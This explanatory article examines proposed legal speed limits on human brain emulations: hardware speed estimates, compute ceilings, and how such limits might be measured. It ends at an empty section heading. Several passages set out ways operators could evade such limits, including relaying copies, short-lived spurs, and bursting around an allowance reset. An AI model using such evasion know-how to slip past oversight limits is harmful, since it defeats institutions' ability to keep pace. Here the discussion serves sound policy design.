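# Legal speed limits on human brain emulations

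## What emulations are and why their speed might be limited

A human brain emulation would be a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Much of the older literature calls this an "upload." No human brain emulation exists. If one did, its speed of thought would depend on the computer running it, and on good enough hardware it might think many times faster than the original person. A legal speed limit would cap emulations at or near human speed for some transition period, so that human institutions could keep up with them.

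### From a brain to a running program

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, one of a series of online summaries of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists three steps for making an emulation: scanning, translation and simulation. With present methods, scanning a brain in enough detail destroys it. Technicians chemically fix the tissue after death, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. The microscope can resolve single synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.

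Translation turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, people correct its mistakes, and the result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the brain. Modellers then give every neuron an equation for how it responds to its inputs, and every synapse a strength and perhaps a rule for how that strength changes with use. The wiring diagram leaves many of these numbers undetermined, so *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recordings of neural activity in living brains as a separate requirement. Finally, a computer runs the equations forward in time, and a real or virtual body supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements.

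Making an emulation doesn't require a theory of how people think. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared it to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding the program.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" for a model that matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, and "simulation" for one that matches the outputs by any means. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A speed limit on emulations, as the term is used here, would therefore not apply to the diary model.

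Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, measured by how much thinking it has done. The speed-up factor is subjective time divided by clock time, so 1× is human speed and 10× is ten subjective hours per clock hour. At 1,000×, an emulation experiences 8,000 hours in an eight-hour working day, equal to eleven months of unbroken experience or four years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. In a full clock day, it experiences about 2.7 years. The factor can also be below one. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest emulations as a tenth of a billionth of human speed. An emulation running at that speed since the birth of the universe would have experienced about a year by now.

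### Speed, numbers and quality

Speed is only one of the ways in which a mind could outdo a human one. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series of summaries, sets out as follows:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves when somebody adds minds or organises them better.
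- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, and it need not be any faster at the things they can do. The comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals.

Speeding up one mind can have a different effect from adding more minds. If one person is looking for a fact on the internet, running that person ten times faster gets the answer in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once may finish only a little earlier than one. Bostrom also thinks that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since a fast enough mind could use its extra time to design a better one.

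An emulation on fast hardware would be a speed superintelligence. It could also become part of a collective superintelligence through copying. Each copy is another running instance of the same emulation, with its own experiences from the moment of copying. A speed limit directly restricts only speed superintelligence, so by itself it would not stop a company from running a million copies at 1×.

### The human-level start

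Some people who think about advanced AI have hoped for emulations on grounds of safety. Their claim, here called the human-level start, is that emulations would be safer than newly designed AI because they begin with human abilities and human motives. *Superintelligence 27*, the summary of Bostrom's discussion, lists three supposed benefits: people understand the performance of emulations better, emulations would inherit human values, and they might bring a slower take-off, meaning a more gradual passage to minds far beyond the human level. Arranged as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

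1. An emulation begins with the abilities of the person scanned. It is no cleverer than that person, and its early advantages come from running faster or in more copies.
2. It begins with that person's motives too. Somebody who cared about other people before the scan still cares about them afterwards.
3. People have long experience of how minds with human abilities and human motives behave, and have no such experience of a mind designed from scratch. They can therefore predict an emulation better.
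4. Since emulations would at first gain in speed and number and hardly at all in quality, the transition might go more slowly, and a slower transition may be easier to control.

On this view, a society that gets emulations before other powerful AI enters the dangerous period with minds it already roughly understands. Bostrom raised doubts about all three benefits, noting for example that humans are often not very nice. Still, the hope continues to motivate work in the field. Zanichelli and colleagues mention it among the reasons for pursuing emulation. Their co-author Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes starting with much the same idea and becoming less certain of it as AI advanced quickly.

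A speed limit bears on the first premise, that emulations would start with human abilities. This is true per subjective hour, but an emulation running at 1,000× does four years of work in one working day, with one person's judgment and conscience. Someone who accepts the premise could therefore want a speed limit to keep emulations' abilities at a human level for longer, while people learn to live with the new minds. This is an inference from the argument, not one of Bostrom's three benefits.

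### Why human institutions would struggle to keep pace

The other half of the case concerns the people and institutions that would have to respond. This full argument is also a reconstruction from published parts. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly relative to their own members. If somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once, but the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the employee there. *Superintelligence 27* lists "less opportunity to respond" among the drawbacks of a fast transition. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a blog post on Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, says that speed and copying together could turn a single upload into a vast population of very fast thinkers, and that humanity would be unlikely to keep up.

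Courts, legislatures and regulators are slow partly on purpose. They give notice, hear the other side, collect evidence, vote and allow appeals. Each step takes clock time, and a party that thinks faster experiences the wait as longer. The table shows this for three illustrative periods.

| Speed-up factor | Eight-hour working day | 90-day agency review | Two-year lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 8 hours | 90 days | 2 years |
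| 10× | 80 hours | 2.5 years | 20 years |
| 100× | 800 hours | 25 years | 200 years |
| 1,000× | 8,000 hours | 246 years | 2,000 years |

With everyone at 1×, a 90-day review lasts 90 days for both sides. At 10×, the legal process looks strained but recognisable, since human litigants do sometimes wait many years. At 1,000×, it is hard to see what a court order would accomplish. The emulation it was aimed at would have had centuries of subjective time to change its methods, move its assets or find gaps in the wording, as would any copies running at the same speed. A regulator could also expect to learn of a harmful practice only after those responsible had replaced it with another.

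This argument is somewhat weaker for work that depends on the physical world, because a mind running at 1,000× still has to wait for concrete to set and post to arrive. Hanson thought the first uploads might gain little from great speed, because most of their co-workers would be ordinary humans and the machinery around them would run at a pace that suits humans. He expected the advantage to grow as uploads came to deal mainly with one another. So the worry seems strongest for work done entirely on computers, such as writing software or trading securities, and for a later stage in which whole communities of emulations share a high speed. Institutions might also get faster, possibly by employing emulations, and a temporary limit is meant to give them time to adapt.

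### Where the idea came from

Hanson had already raised most of the relevant ideas in a 1994 paper. He pictured uploads running at very different speeds, which might create strong social hierarchies where some uploads "might even be 'gods' in comparison to others". In one of his calculations, a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall had a brain that ran about 260 times faster than usual to match the body's quicker movements. He also thought that voters who faced wage competition from "machine-people" might demand a ban on uploading or tight restrictions on copying.

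Hanson opposed such measures. He argued that without a world government or strong international agreements, some other country would develop uploads anyway, and that even with them, people might upload and copy in secret. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so a delayed transition would probably be more sudden. He preferred to integrate uploads fully into ordinary society and, if voters insisted on some measure, to tax them. He never discussed a legal cap on speed, but anyone drafting one will have to answer these arguments.

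The words "speed limits" appear two years later on the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities through technology. In November 1996 Chris Hind (1996) invited the list to imagine how faster brains would change society. By December a thread had the subject line "Programmed Ignorance, Uploading & Speed Limits". One contributor imagined an elite with the highest processing speeds and a poor class that had to steal processor time. Dan Hook (1996) answered that slow uploads could still publish their ideas and work their way up, though faster ones would control more bodies and build up wealth sooner, much as the rich do now. Mark Grant (1996) thought fast minds would still need slow ones, because a rich mind a thousand times faster than a poor one could double its effective processing power by hiring a thousand of the poor.

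Neither of them proposes a law; they discuss only how fast a given upload can afford to run. The closest thing to a proposed legal limit is a remark by Eugene Leitl (1996), who expected fierce competition for computing resources and dismissed the idea that uploads might slow down as a courtesy to talk with humans: "slowing your timebase for them? why, on earth?"

Later writers mostly take high speed for granted or want more of it. Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, predicts a runaway race among uploads to think faster than one another, limited only by physics. Henson calculates that, because of the speed of light, uploads running at a million times human speed would have to live within 300 metres of each other to converse with no more than two subjective seconds of delay, probably deep in the ocean for cooling. *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, an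 online dialogue, discusses one researcher's plan to achieve human uploads before 2040. The plan's attraction is that it would upload the people who work on making AI safe and run them faster. The Scientific American post considers a different restraint, which is holding off on the neuroscience and imaging research that leads to uploading. Its author suggests that there is a case for this but doubts that it would be worth the loss to medicine.

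No statute limits the speed of emulations, since none exist yet to regulate, and no explicit, detailed proposal for such a law has been found. The closest published proposals would ban or tax uploads, restrict copying, or slow the research, so anyone who wants to argue about a speed limit first has to define the policy.

### Brain emulation in late 2026

Researchers can still model only very small animals. Models of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, reproduce particular behaviours in a simulated body, but the best recordings capture only about half of those neurons, and only for a few minutes. In 2024 a Berkeley group published a model of all the roughly 140,000 neurons in the fruit fly's brain, and it reproduced some of the activity behind feeding and grooming. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron in the model had the same parameters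 and that a single constant, set by trial and error, scaled all the connections. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a fly-brain model that walks and grooms in a virtual body, but it cannot form a memory, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). In September Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map*, and enthusiasts soon had versions of it playing video games. Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". The version that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of its visual input.

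Schons reports models of only parts of the mouse brain, such as 50,000 neurons from the visual cortex, out of about 70 million in the whole brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost at least $7 billion. Schons now thinks it could be done in about five years for $100 million. The closest thing to a human-scale emulation is a 2024 project at Fudan University in China, which simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, taking ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from a coarse MRI scan, so the simulation did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

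Schons thinks a human brain will run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". In 2014 Bostrom guessed very roughly mid-century, and the Scientific American post said it could take centuries. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Hanson's scenario assumed that designing an intelligent machine would prove harder than copying a brain, but AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. Before the recent surge in AI, Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 0% of the most-cited AI researchers and 46% of attendees at conferences on artificial general intelligence. Forecasters who compare the two timelines now generally expect human emulation to come after human-level AI, if it comes at all. If they are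 right, a law on emulation speed would take effect in a society where other fast machine minds already take part in courts and markets.

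## How fast an emulation could run

A speed limit restrains an emulation only if the emulation could otherwise run faster. Estimates of the top speed range from about 5× for early emulations on ordinary AI chips to about 1,000,000× on hardware that nobody has built. A 10× limit would change nothing at first if the low estimate is right, but would rule out almost all possible speeds if the high one is.

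### The argument for a million-fold speed-up

The high estimate comes from Hanson (2016), who imagines an economy of cheap emulations in *The Age of Em*. He claims that the cost of running an emulation stays roughly proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed, because the brain's billions of slow neurons work in parallel and a programmer can divide them among many processors. A 10× emulation would need ten times the computing power of a 1× emulation but would get through a subjective hour in a tenth of the time, so that hour would cost about the same. At some speed, cost starts to rise faster than speed, because some steps must happen in order and signals take time to cross the machine. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed.

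*Scales*, the chapter that estimates this speed, makes two comparisons:

1. *Sending signals.* Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If signal delay is what limits an emulation, and its hardware is the size of a brain, this ratio is the maximum speed-up. Smaller hardware would allow more.
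2. *Computing the response.* A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react. The fastest electronic circuits Hanson knew of could switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly 10 billion times faster. Suppose a parallel program needs 10,000 of those cycles to work out whether a neuron fires. It would finish in 15 billionths of a second, and the emulation would run about a million times faster than the brain.

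Hanson assumes 10,000 cycles on the grounds that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many. He also requires energy and cooling to be cheap enough to make such fast circuits worth using. Ordinary processors are much slower, at around two billion cycles a second, so 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds (millionths of a second) and the same calculation gives a speedup of 4,000× instead of a million.

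The size of the machine matters just as much. At 1,000,000×, one millisecond of brain time passes in a billionth of a second, during which a signal at half the speed of light travels 15 centimetres. The whole emulation would therefore have to fit into a space about the size of a human head. An emulation spread across a 150-metre hall could run at about 1,000× at most. These rough limits account only for signal speed and leave out the time needed for computation.

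### How much computing a brain needs

The computing an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it has to include, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. The top of that range is a million billion times the bottom. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded in 2020 that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks, which is easier than reproducing how one particular brain performs them.

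Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) consider two models. In the simpler one, each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks the ion channels that carry its electrical currents, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their report, estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Even the more detailed model leaves out the long-term changes in synapses that store new memories, which an emulation would need for almost any job.

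### Why early emulations might stop at about 5×

The low figure comes from a rough estimate posted online in 2026, which starts from the five-compartment model and adds long-term memory. The author prepared it partly with an AI model, which also wrote most of the appendix behind the hardware numbers. By this estimate, one emulation would need computing hardware equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, chips widely used for AI, with 20,000 as the central figure. It would reach at most about 5×.

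Memory determines how many chips the cluster needs. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, and the cluster has to hold the current state of every synapse, active or not. This takes between 1 and 3.5 petabytes, depending mainly on how many weak synapses the programmers can safely delete.

The speed then follows from how long each step takes. The program advances the brain by 0.1 milliseconds at a time, and in the estimate all the chips must exchange results before the next step begins. With 20,000 chips, each one handles 4.3 million neurons. A neuron needs about 345 operations per step, so a chip has about 1.5 billion operations to do, and at roughly 130 trillion a second that takes 11 microseconds. The time available shrinks as the emulation speeds up:

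| Speed-up factor | Time available per step | Neuron computation | Left for communication and synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 11 | 89 |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 11 | 9 |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | 11 | none |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | 11 | none |

The failure at 10× assumes that the developer buys only as many chips as the memory requires. With 40,000 chips, the computation takes under 6 of the 10 microseconds in each step, which leaves about 4 for everything else. That is tight but perhaps not hopeless. With 10,000 chips, the computation takes 23 microseconds, which is too long even for 5×. At 100×, extra chips stop helping because each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a single message between machines takes. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.07 microseconds for one hop across the network of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

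The memory estimate agrees well with that of Zanichelli and colleagues, whose one to three petabytes would fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100s. The computing estimate agrees only under a further assumption. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, an emulation would need about 77,000 H100s to run at human speed, and a cluster of 20,000 would run it at about a quarter of that speed.

The online estimate avoids this by assuming event-driven simulation, in which the program updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it. A typical neuron in the cortex fires only a few times a second, while the program takes 10,000 steps a second, so nearly all the synapse updates in an ordinary simulation process no signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the method to cut computation by several orders of magnitude. That looks too generous for the five-compartment model, in which the neurons account for about 2% of the computation and still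 need updating at every step, so the saving can't exceed about fifty-fold. A fifty-fold saving would be enough here, but Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the method's overhead may grow in large, busy networks and that few software frameworks support it. They conclude only that real-time human emulation "may be feasible in the not-too-distant future", so the online estimate is the only support for the 5× figure.

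The estimate may be too pessimistic about communication. A signal takes time to cross a synapse, and Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* that simulators usually exchange signals only once per shortest synaptic delay. If the shortest delay between neurons on different chips were one millisecond, the chips could compute ten steps between exchanges. At 100×, they would have ten microseconds per exchange instead of one.

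### What existing simulations achieve

The largest simulations run far slower than a human brain, even though their neurons are much simpler than the five-compartment kind. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an earlier simulation of 65 billion neurons on IBM's Blue Gene/Q supercomputer that ran 388 times slower than real time. The 2024 Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons was faster. Its usually quoted speed, 1/120 of real time, is the slowest of three results in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022). One second of brain time took 65 seconds to compute when neurons fired about seven times a second, 79 seconds at 15 firings a second and 119 seconds at 30.

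That simulation was easier to run than a real emulation would be. It used steps of one millisecond, ten times longer than those in the timing calculation. Its neurons averaged at most about 1,000 synapses each, while a human neuron may have 10,000, and it left out synaptic delays and learning. Its 14,012 graphics processors had about 0.22 petabytes of memory in total, while an emulation might need one to three petabytes.

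In September 2026 Feng and colleagues reported a simulation with the same number of neurons and about twice as many synapses, 100 trillion, on 18,432 nodes of LineShine. Their main results were about scale and efficiency, not speed relative to a brain. The program sustained 24 million billion operations a second, only about 1% of the nodes' combined peak. Brain simulation requires little arithmetic but must fetch many small pieces of data from scattered places, so processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

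Feng and colleagues also cut memory use to 22% of its original level in one test by regenerating synapses from a random-number formula whenever the program needed them. This works because the synapses are random and never change, whereas an emulation of a particular person would have to store that person's real synapses.

Small networks can run faster than real time. Researchers often compare hardware on a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In October 2026, Schöfmann and colleagues ran it at a record 22.7 times real time on four Graphcore processors, which keep their memory on the chip next to the computing cores.

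| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Gene/Q | 65 billion | Supercomputer | 1/388 |
| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| Cortex model | 77,000 | One graphics card | 3.7× |
| Cortex model | 77,000 | 35 reprogrammable circuit boards | 20× |
| Schöfmann and colleagues | 77,000 | Four Graphcore processors | 22.7× |

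When Schöfmann and colleagues doubled the number of processors to eight, the speed fell to 15.6×. The network needed so little computation that the extra communication slowed it more than the extra processors sped it up. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, which relies on spreading the work across ever more processors. Brain modellers hope for 100×, but for studying pieces of brain tissue rather than whole brains.

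### What would raise the ceiling

Hanson assumes mature hardware that is highly parallel and specialised for emulation, while the online estimate uses general-purpose chips that companies can buy now. They also differ on the speed at which memory becomes the main expense. According to AI Impacts' account of Hanson's reasoning, a faster emulation needs more computing power but about the same amount of memory, so cost stops being proportional to speed when the speed is low enough for memory to be the main expense. Hanson placed that point far below human speed, but on H100s memory still determines the number of chips at several times human speed. This may be partly because a very slow emulation can keep its synapses on cheap disks, while a fast one needs them in expensive memory beside the processor.

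Better general-purpose chips may raise the limit only slowly. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak computing rates have roughly tripled every two years, while the bandwidth of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. At those rates, computing would grow about 240-fold in a decade and bandwidth about fivefold. Network latency, the delay before a message arrives, may be a bigger problem than bandwidth. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (2019), an analysis of how brain simulations perform, identifies latency as the major bottleneck for very large networks.

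Specialised hardware could help more, by putting memory and computation in the same place and shortening the distance between them. The Graphcore result supports this, but scaled up by neuron count, a human brain would fill more than four million of those processors, and spreading it over so many would bring the communication problem back. Intel's Hala Point, a system whose chips imitate the brain's event-driven processing, holds 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. A human brain has about 75 times as many neurons and, at 170 trillion, about 1,300 times as many synapses. Heat also limits how compact the machine could be. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts, too much heat to remove from a box the size of a head.

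A compressed model could raise the achievable speed more suddenly. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s were enough, the arithmetic for one emulation at 1× would need about eight H100s. At 1,000×, it would need about 8,000, fewer than the detailed model needs just to hold its synapses. Whether the compressed model could run at 1,000× would depend on how often its parts had to exchange data. Developers might build such a model by training a neural network to imitate an emulation, or pieces of one. But a network that copied only the outputs would be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense, like the model trained on a diary, and it might not keep the person's memories or judgment over months of subjective time.

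### When each limit would matter

A 1× limit would matter once emulations could exceed human speed, which could be almost immediately according to the online estimate. A developer with 20,000 chips would have bought them for their memory. At 1×, neuron computation would occupy the chips for only 11 of every 100 microseconds, so the developer could reach 5× without more chips, and the limit would leave much of the cluster's capacity unused. The limit would not affect emulations that ran like the Fudan simulation or lacked efficient event-driven software.

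A 10× limit would probably not slow the first detailed emulations. It would matter once developers bought many more chips than they needed to hold the emulation in memory, reduced the communication delays, or found a way to compress the model. Until then, the fastest emulations might run at around 5×. A 90-day agency review would last about 15 months for them, which is slow but similar to waits that human companies put up with.

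A 1,000× limit would matter only if emulations ran on compact, specialised hardware of the kind Hanson imagines or used models far simpler than the five-compartment one. Even then it might restrain only a minority, because Hanson expects emulations to typically run at about 1,000×, with managers and programmers among the faster workers. The limit would also be too high for human courts to keep up.

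The technology that arrives last also affects which limits matter when the first emulation starts. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) ran 100,000 scenarios built largely on his own guesses. Computing hardware arrived last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware comes last, the first emulation has little or no spare computing power. It may even run below 1×, since a project willing to accept a slow emulation can have one sooner. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, computing power may have been accumulating for years, and very fast emulations could follow at once, up to the limits of parallel hardware.

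The second case now looks more likely. Zanichelli and colleagues think that a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, is already close to what a moderately detailed human emulation needs, while no one has mapped even a mouse brain. But if hardware still has today's communication delays when emulation becomes possible, most of the surplus computing power would go into running more copies, and each copy would run only modestly faster.

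## Choosing what the law limits and at what level

Drafters of a speed limit have to decide what inspectors will measure. The natural candidate is each emulation's speed-up factor, because it determines how long a 90-day review feels to the emulation waiting for it. The law could instead cap the total subjective hours that one operator runs in a day, or cap computing rate without regard to subjective time. No published proposal seems to compare these options for emulations, so most of the arguments for and against them are inferences. The closest detailed proposal is one for limiting AI systems.

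### Speed, hours or computing rate

A limit on each mind's speed follows the purpose of the law most closely. An inspector who can see the program running can also measure a detailed emulation's speed fairly easily. If the program advances the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 10,000 steps a second is 1× and 50,000 is 5×. The inspector has to check the length of the steps as well as their number, since a program with one-millisecond steps reaches 1× at 1,000 steps a second. Hanson writes that weighting emulations' votes by speed in elections seems feasible but requires intrusive monitoring. A speed limit would need the same information.

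A company could obey such a limit and still get a lot done quickly. It could divide a job among a hundred copies running at 1×. It could also have one emulation at 1× direct ordinary AI software, which the limit does not cover, and approve contracts that the software drafts in seconds.

A cap on total subjective hours would cover the hundred copies, but it treats very different situations alike. An operator allowed 24,000 subjective hours a day could run 1,000 emulations at 1× or one at 1,000×, and a court order could do little to restrain the fast one. The operator could also set up ten subsidiaries and claim an allowance for each. A cap on hours might supplement a speed limit, but it is a poor replacement for one.

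Computing rate is attractive because an inspector can estimate it from the chips in a building, without knowing what program they run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, makes a similar case for basing AI rules on the computing used to train a model, which is objective and which regulators can verify afterwards. The article recommends using such a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having a way to update it. A speed limit stated in computing terms would need to be set more accurately than a filter, because exceeding it would itself be the offence.

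### What Aguirre's ceilings would allow

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments impose hard limits on AI computing. No system could run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the total computation behind any output, including training, could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. Operators would have to report systems above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Aguirre calls the two limits starting values, "adjustable as appropriate". He intends them to prevent superintelligence, partly because of its speed, which he illustrates by asking the reader to imagine running a company where everyone else works a hundred times faster.

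The speed that the rate ceiling would allow is the ceiling divided by the computing an emulation needs at 1×. The first three figures below come from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the online estimate that is also the source of the 5× speed for early emulations. The last is Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain at its tasks.

| Computing needed at 1× (FLOP/s) | Kind of emulation | Top speed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Speed at which reporting starts | Subjective time until 10²⁷ FLOP |
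|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | Detailed, ordinary software | 7× | 0.07× | 2.3 years |
| 10¹⁸ | Detailed, event-driven, pessimistic | 100× | 1× | 32 years |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Detailed, event-driven, optimistic | 333× | 3.3× | 106 years |
| 10¹⁵ | Heavily compressed | 100,000× | 1,000× | 32,000 years |

The three detailed emulations use nearly the same model of the brain and differ mainly in their software. By switching to event-driven methods, programmers could legally raise the top speed from 7× to somewhere between 100× and 333× without buying more hardware. The 7× figure leaves out long-term memory, which would roughly double the computing required and reduce the speed to about 3×.

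Emulations may not reach most of these speeds. If communication delays limit the first event-driven emulations to about 5×, Aguirre's ceiling would not slow them. The ceiling would also be a poor measure of their speed, because the rate for a network running steadily is approximately the total speed of its cluster, according to Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*. Aguirre counts about 1,000 H100s as 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the 20,000 chips needed to hold one emulation in memory would count as 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a fifth of the ceiling, whether the emulation runs at 1× or 5×.

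The ceiling on total computation would limit how long an emulated person could live. *Keep the Future Human* counts every computation that could have changed an output, going back to the last point where a human significantly changed the input. An emulation's thoughts depend on everything it has experienced since the scan, so its total would keep growing. The most computationally demanding kind of emulation would reach the ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP after 2.3 subjective years, whatever speed it ran at. A conversation with a human might reset the count, but then any operator could avoid the limit by arranging one.

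Aguirre accepts that better algorithms may force the ceilings down or make them irrelevant, and cites a study in which the computing needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If emulation software improved at that rate, a ceiling that allowed 7× would allow about 700× five years later. The regulator could keep lowering the ceiling, but no single figure suits every emulation. Holding heavily compressed emulations to 1× would require a ceiling of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about one H100 by Aguirre's count. That would outlaw detailed emulations and also leading AI models, since the same online estimate puts one running instance of such a model at 8 to 16 H100s. The regulator would therefore need a different ceiling for each kind of emulation, and inspectors would have to know what a program is to apply the right one. A limit on subjective speed requires that knowledge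 from the start, but it does not loosen as software improves.

Computing rate still seems useful for deciding whom to inspect. Aguirre's reporting threshold would cover the most computationally demanding kind of emulation even at a tenth of human speed. It wouldn't cover a heavily compressed emulation until the emulation reached 1,000 times human speed, so the law would probably also need to require registration of any program made from a brain scan, whatever its size.

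### Bursts and averages

A limit on subjective speed has to specify the period over which speed is measured. If the limit applied at every instant, a program that stalled briefly and then caught up, as programs often do, would break the law. Averaging over a longer period avoids this problem and lets an emulation speed up to handle something urgent and rest afterwards.

A day is too long an averaging period, though. An emulation limited to 24 subjective hours per clock day could use them all in 86 seconds at 1,000× and then pause until the next day. If the allowance reset at midnight, it could use one day's allowance just before midnight and the next day's just after. An operator with 1,000 copies could run them in turn for 86 seconds each, so that one was always thinking at 1,000× while every copy kept to a daily average of 1×. Each copy would have to leave notes for the next.

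Short-lived copies are another problem. Hanson expects most work in an emulation economy to be done by "spurs", copies that an emulation makes for a short task and that end or retire when the task is done. At 1,000×, a spur could finish an eight-hour job in 29 seconds. If each new copy got its own allowance of 24 subjective hours a day, the spur would have used only a third of it.

Aguirre's computing rate has a related weakness. Keep the Future Human divides the computation behind each output by the time since the previous output, so a system could think very fast for an hour, hold back its answer for a day and still have a low measured rate.

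An emulation can fit at most the limit multiplied by the averaging period of subjective time into one burst. With a 1× limit averaged over any 60 consecutive seconds, it could get at most a minute ahead of the clock before it had to wait. That is enough time to make up for a network fault but not to rethink a legal strategy, although a minute might still be worth a lot in securities trading. Copies could still work in relay, but each would have to hand over after one subjective minute. The averaging period should be rolling, so that an emulation can't combine the allowances from before and after a reset.

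### Sleep and leisure

A human brain emulation would presumably need sleep, and there is a case for letting it sleep faster than real time. At 100×, eight hours of sleep take about five minutes, so the emulation could be awake at 1× for nearly the whole day. Over a 90-day review, it would have about 2,150 waking hours, compared with 1,440 for a person who sleeps eight hours a night. That's a real advantage, but faster sleep could never give it more than 24 waking hours a day.

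Leisure is harder to exempt. Hanson expects that emulations will usually run faster during leisure than during work, and will perhaps work 12 hours of each subjective day. If they worked at 1× and spent the other 12 hours at 100×, they could do almost 24 hours of work per clock day. More seriously, an inspector can't easily tell a holiday from a planning session. An emulation on a month-long virtual walking tour could spend the whole month thinking about its legal appeal.

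Sleep at least has distinctive patterns of brain activity that an inspector could look for in a detailed simulation. The operator could also block all messages until the emulation woke. The law might therefore exempt a fixed number of hours of sleep and count leisure like any other waking time.

### How high to set the limit

A limit of exactly 1× follows a clear principle, that emulations and humans should get the same time to think. In practice it needs a small tolerance. It is also wasteful, because the emulation needs the whole 20,000-chip cluster at any speed. The online estimate puts the cluster's rent at about $40,000 an hour, so a subjective hour costs about $40,000 at 1× but only $8,000 at 5×.

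A limit of 2× would halve that burden, and a 90-day review would feel like six months. There may be some reason to keep the limit below about 8×. Hanson expects emulations to settle into speed classes, each about eight times faster than the one below, and thinks cities may separate into regions for different speeds. A lower limit might keep emulations and humans in one society, though this inference relies heavily on a forecast about a lightly regulated world. Hanson opposed restrictions on uploads in 1994, but later listed "overly fast ems" (emulations) among the likely market failures of an emulation economy. The legal limit will probably become the normal speed, since operators gain by using all of it, so the drafter should choose a limit that courts could handle if every emulation ran at it.

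The limit could also rise on a schedule. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If processors were already fast, a schedule could be used to make the effects gradual by law. A limit that started at 1× and doubled every two years would reach 8× after six years, 32× after ten and about 1,000× after twenty. Most of the increase would come at the end, and the legislature would have fixed the dates long before it knew how well institutions were adapting. It could instead require a vote before each step, but then the limit would stay where it was if the legislature never voted.

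### Who may grant exceptions

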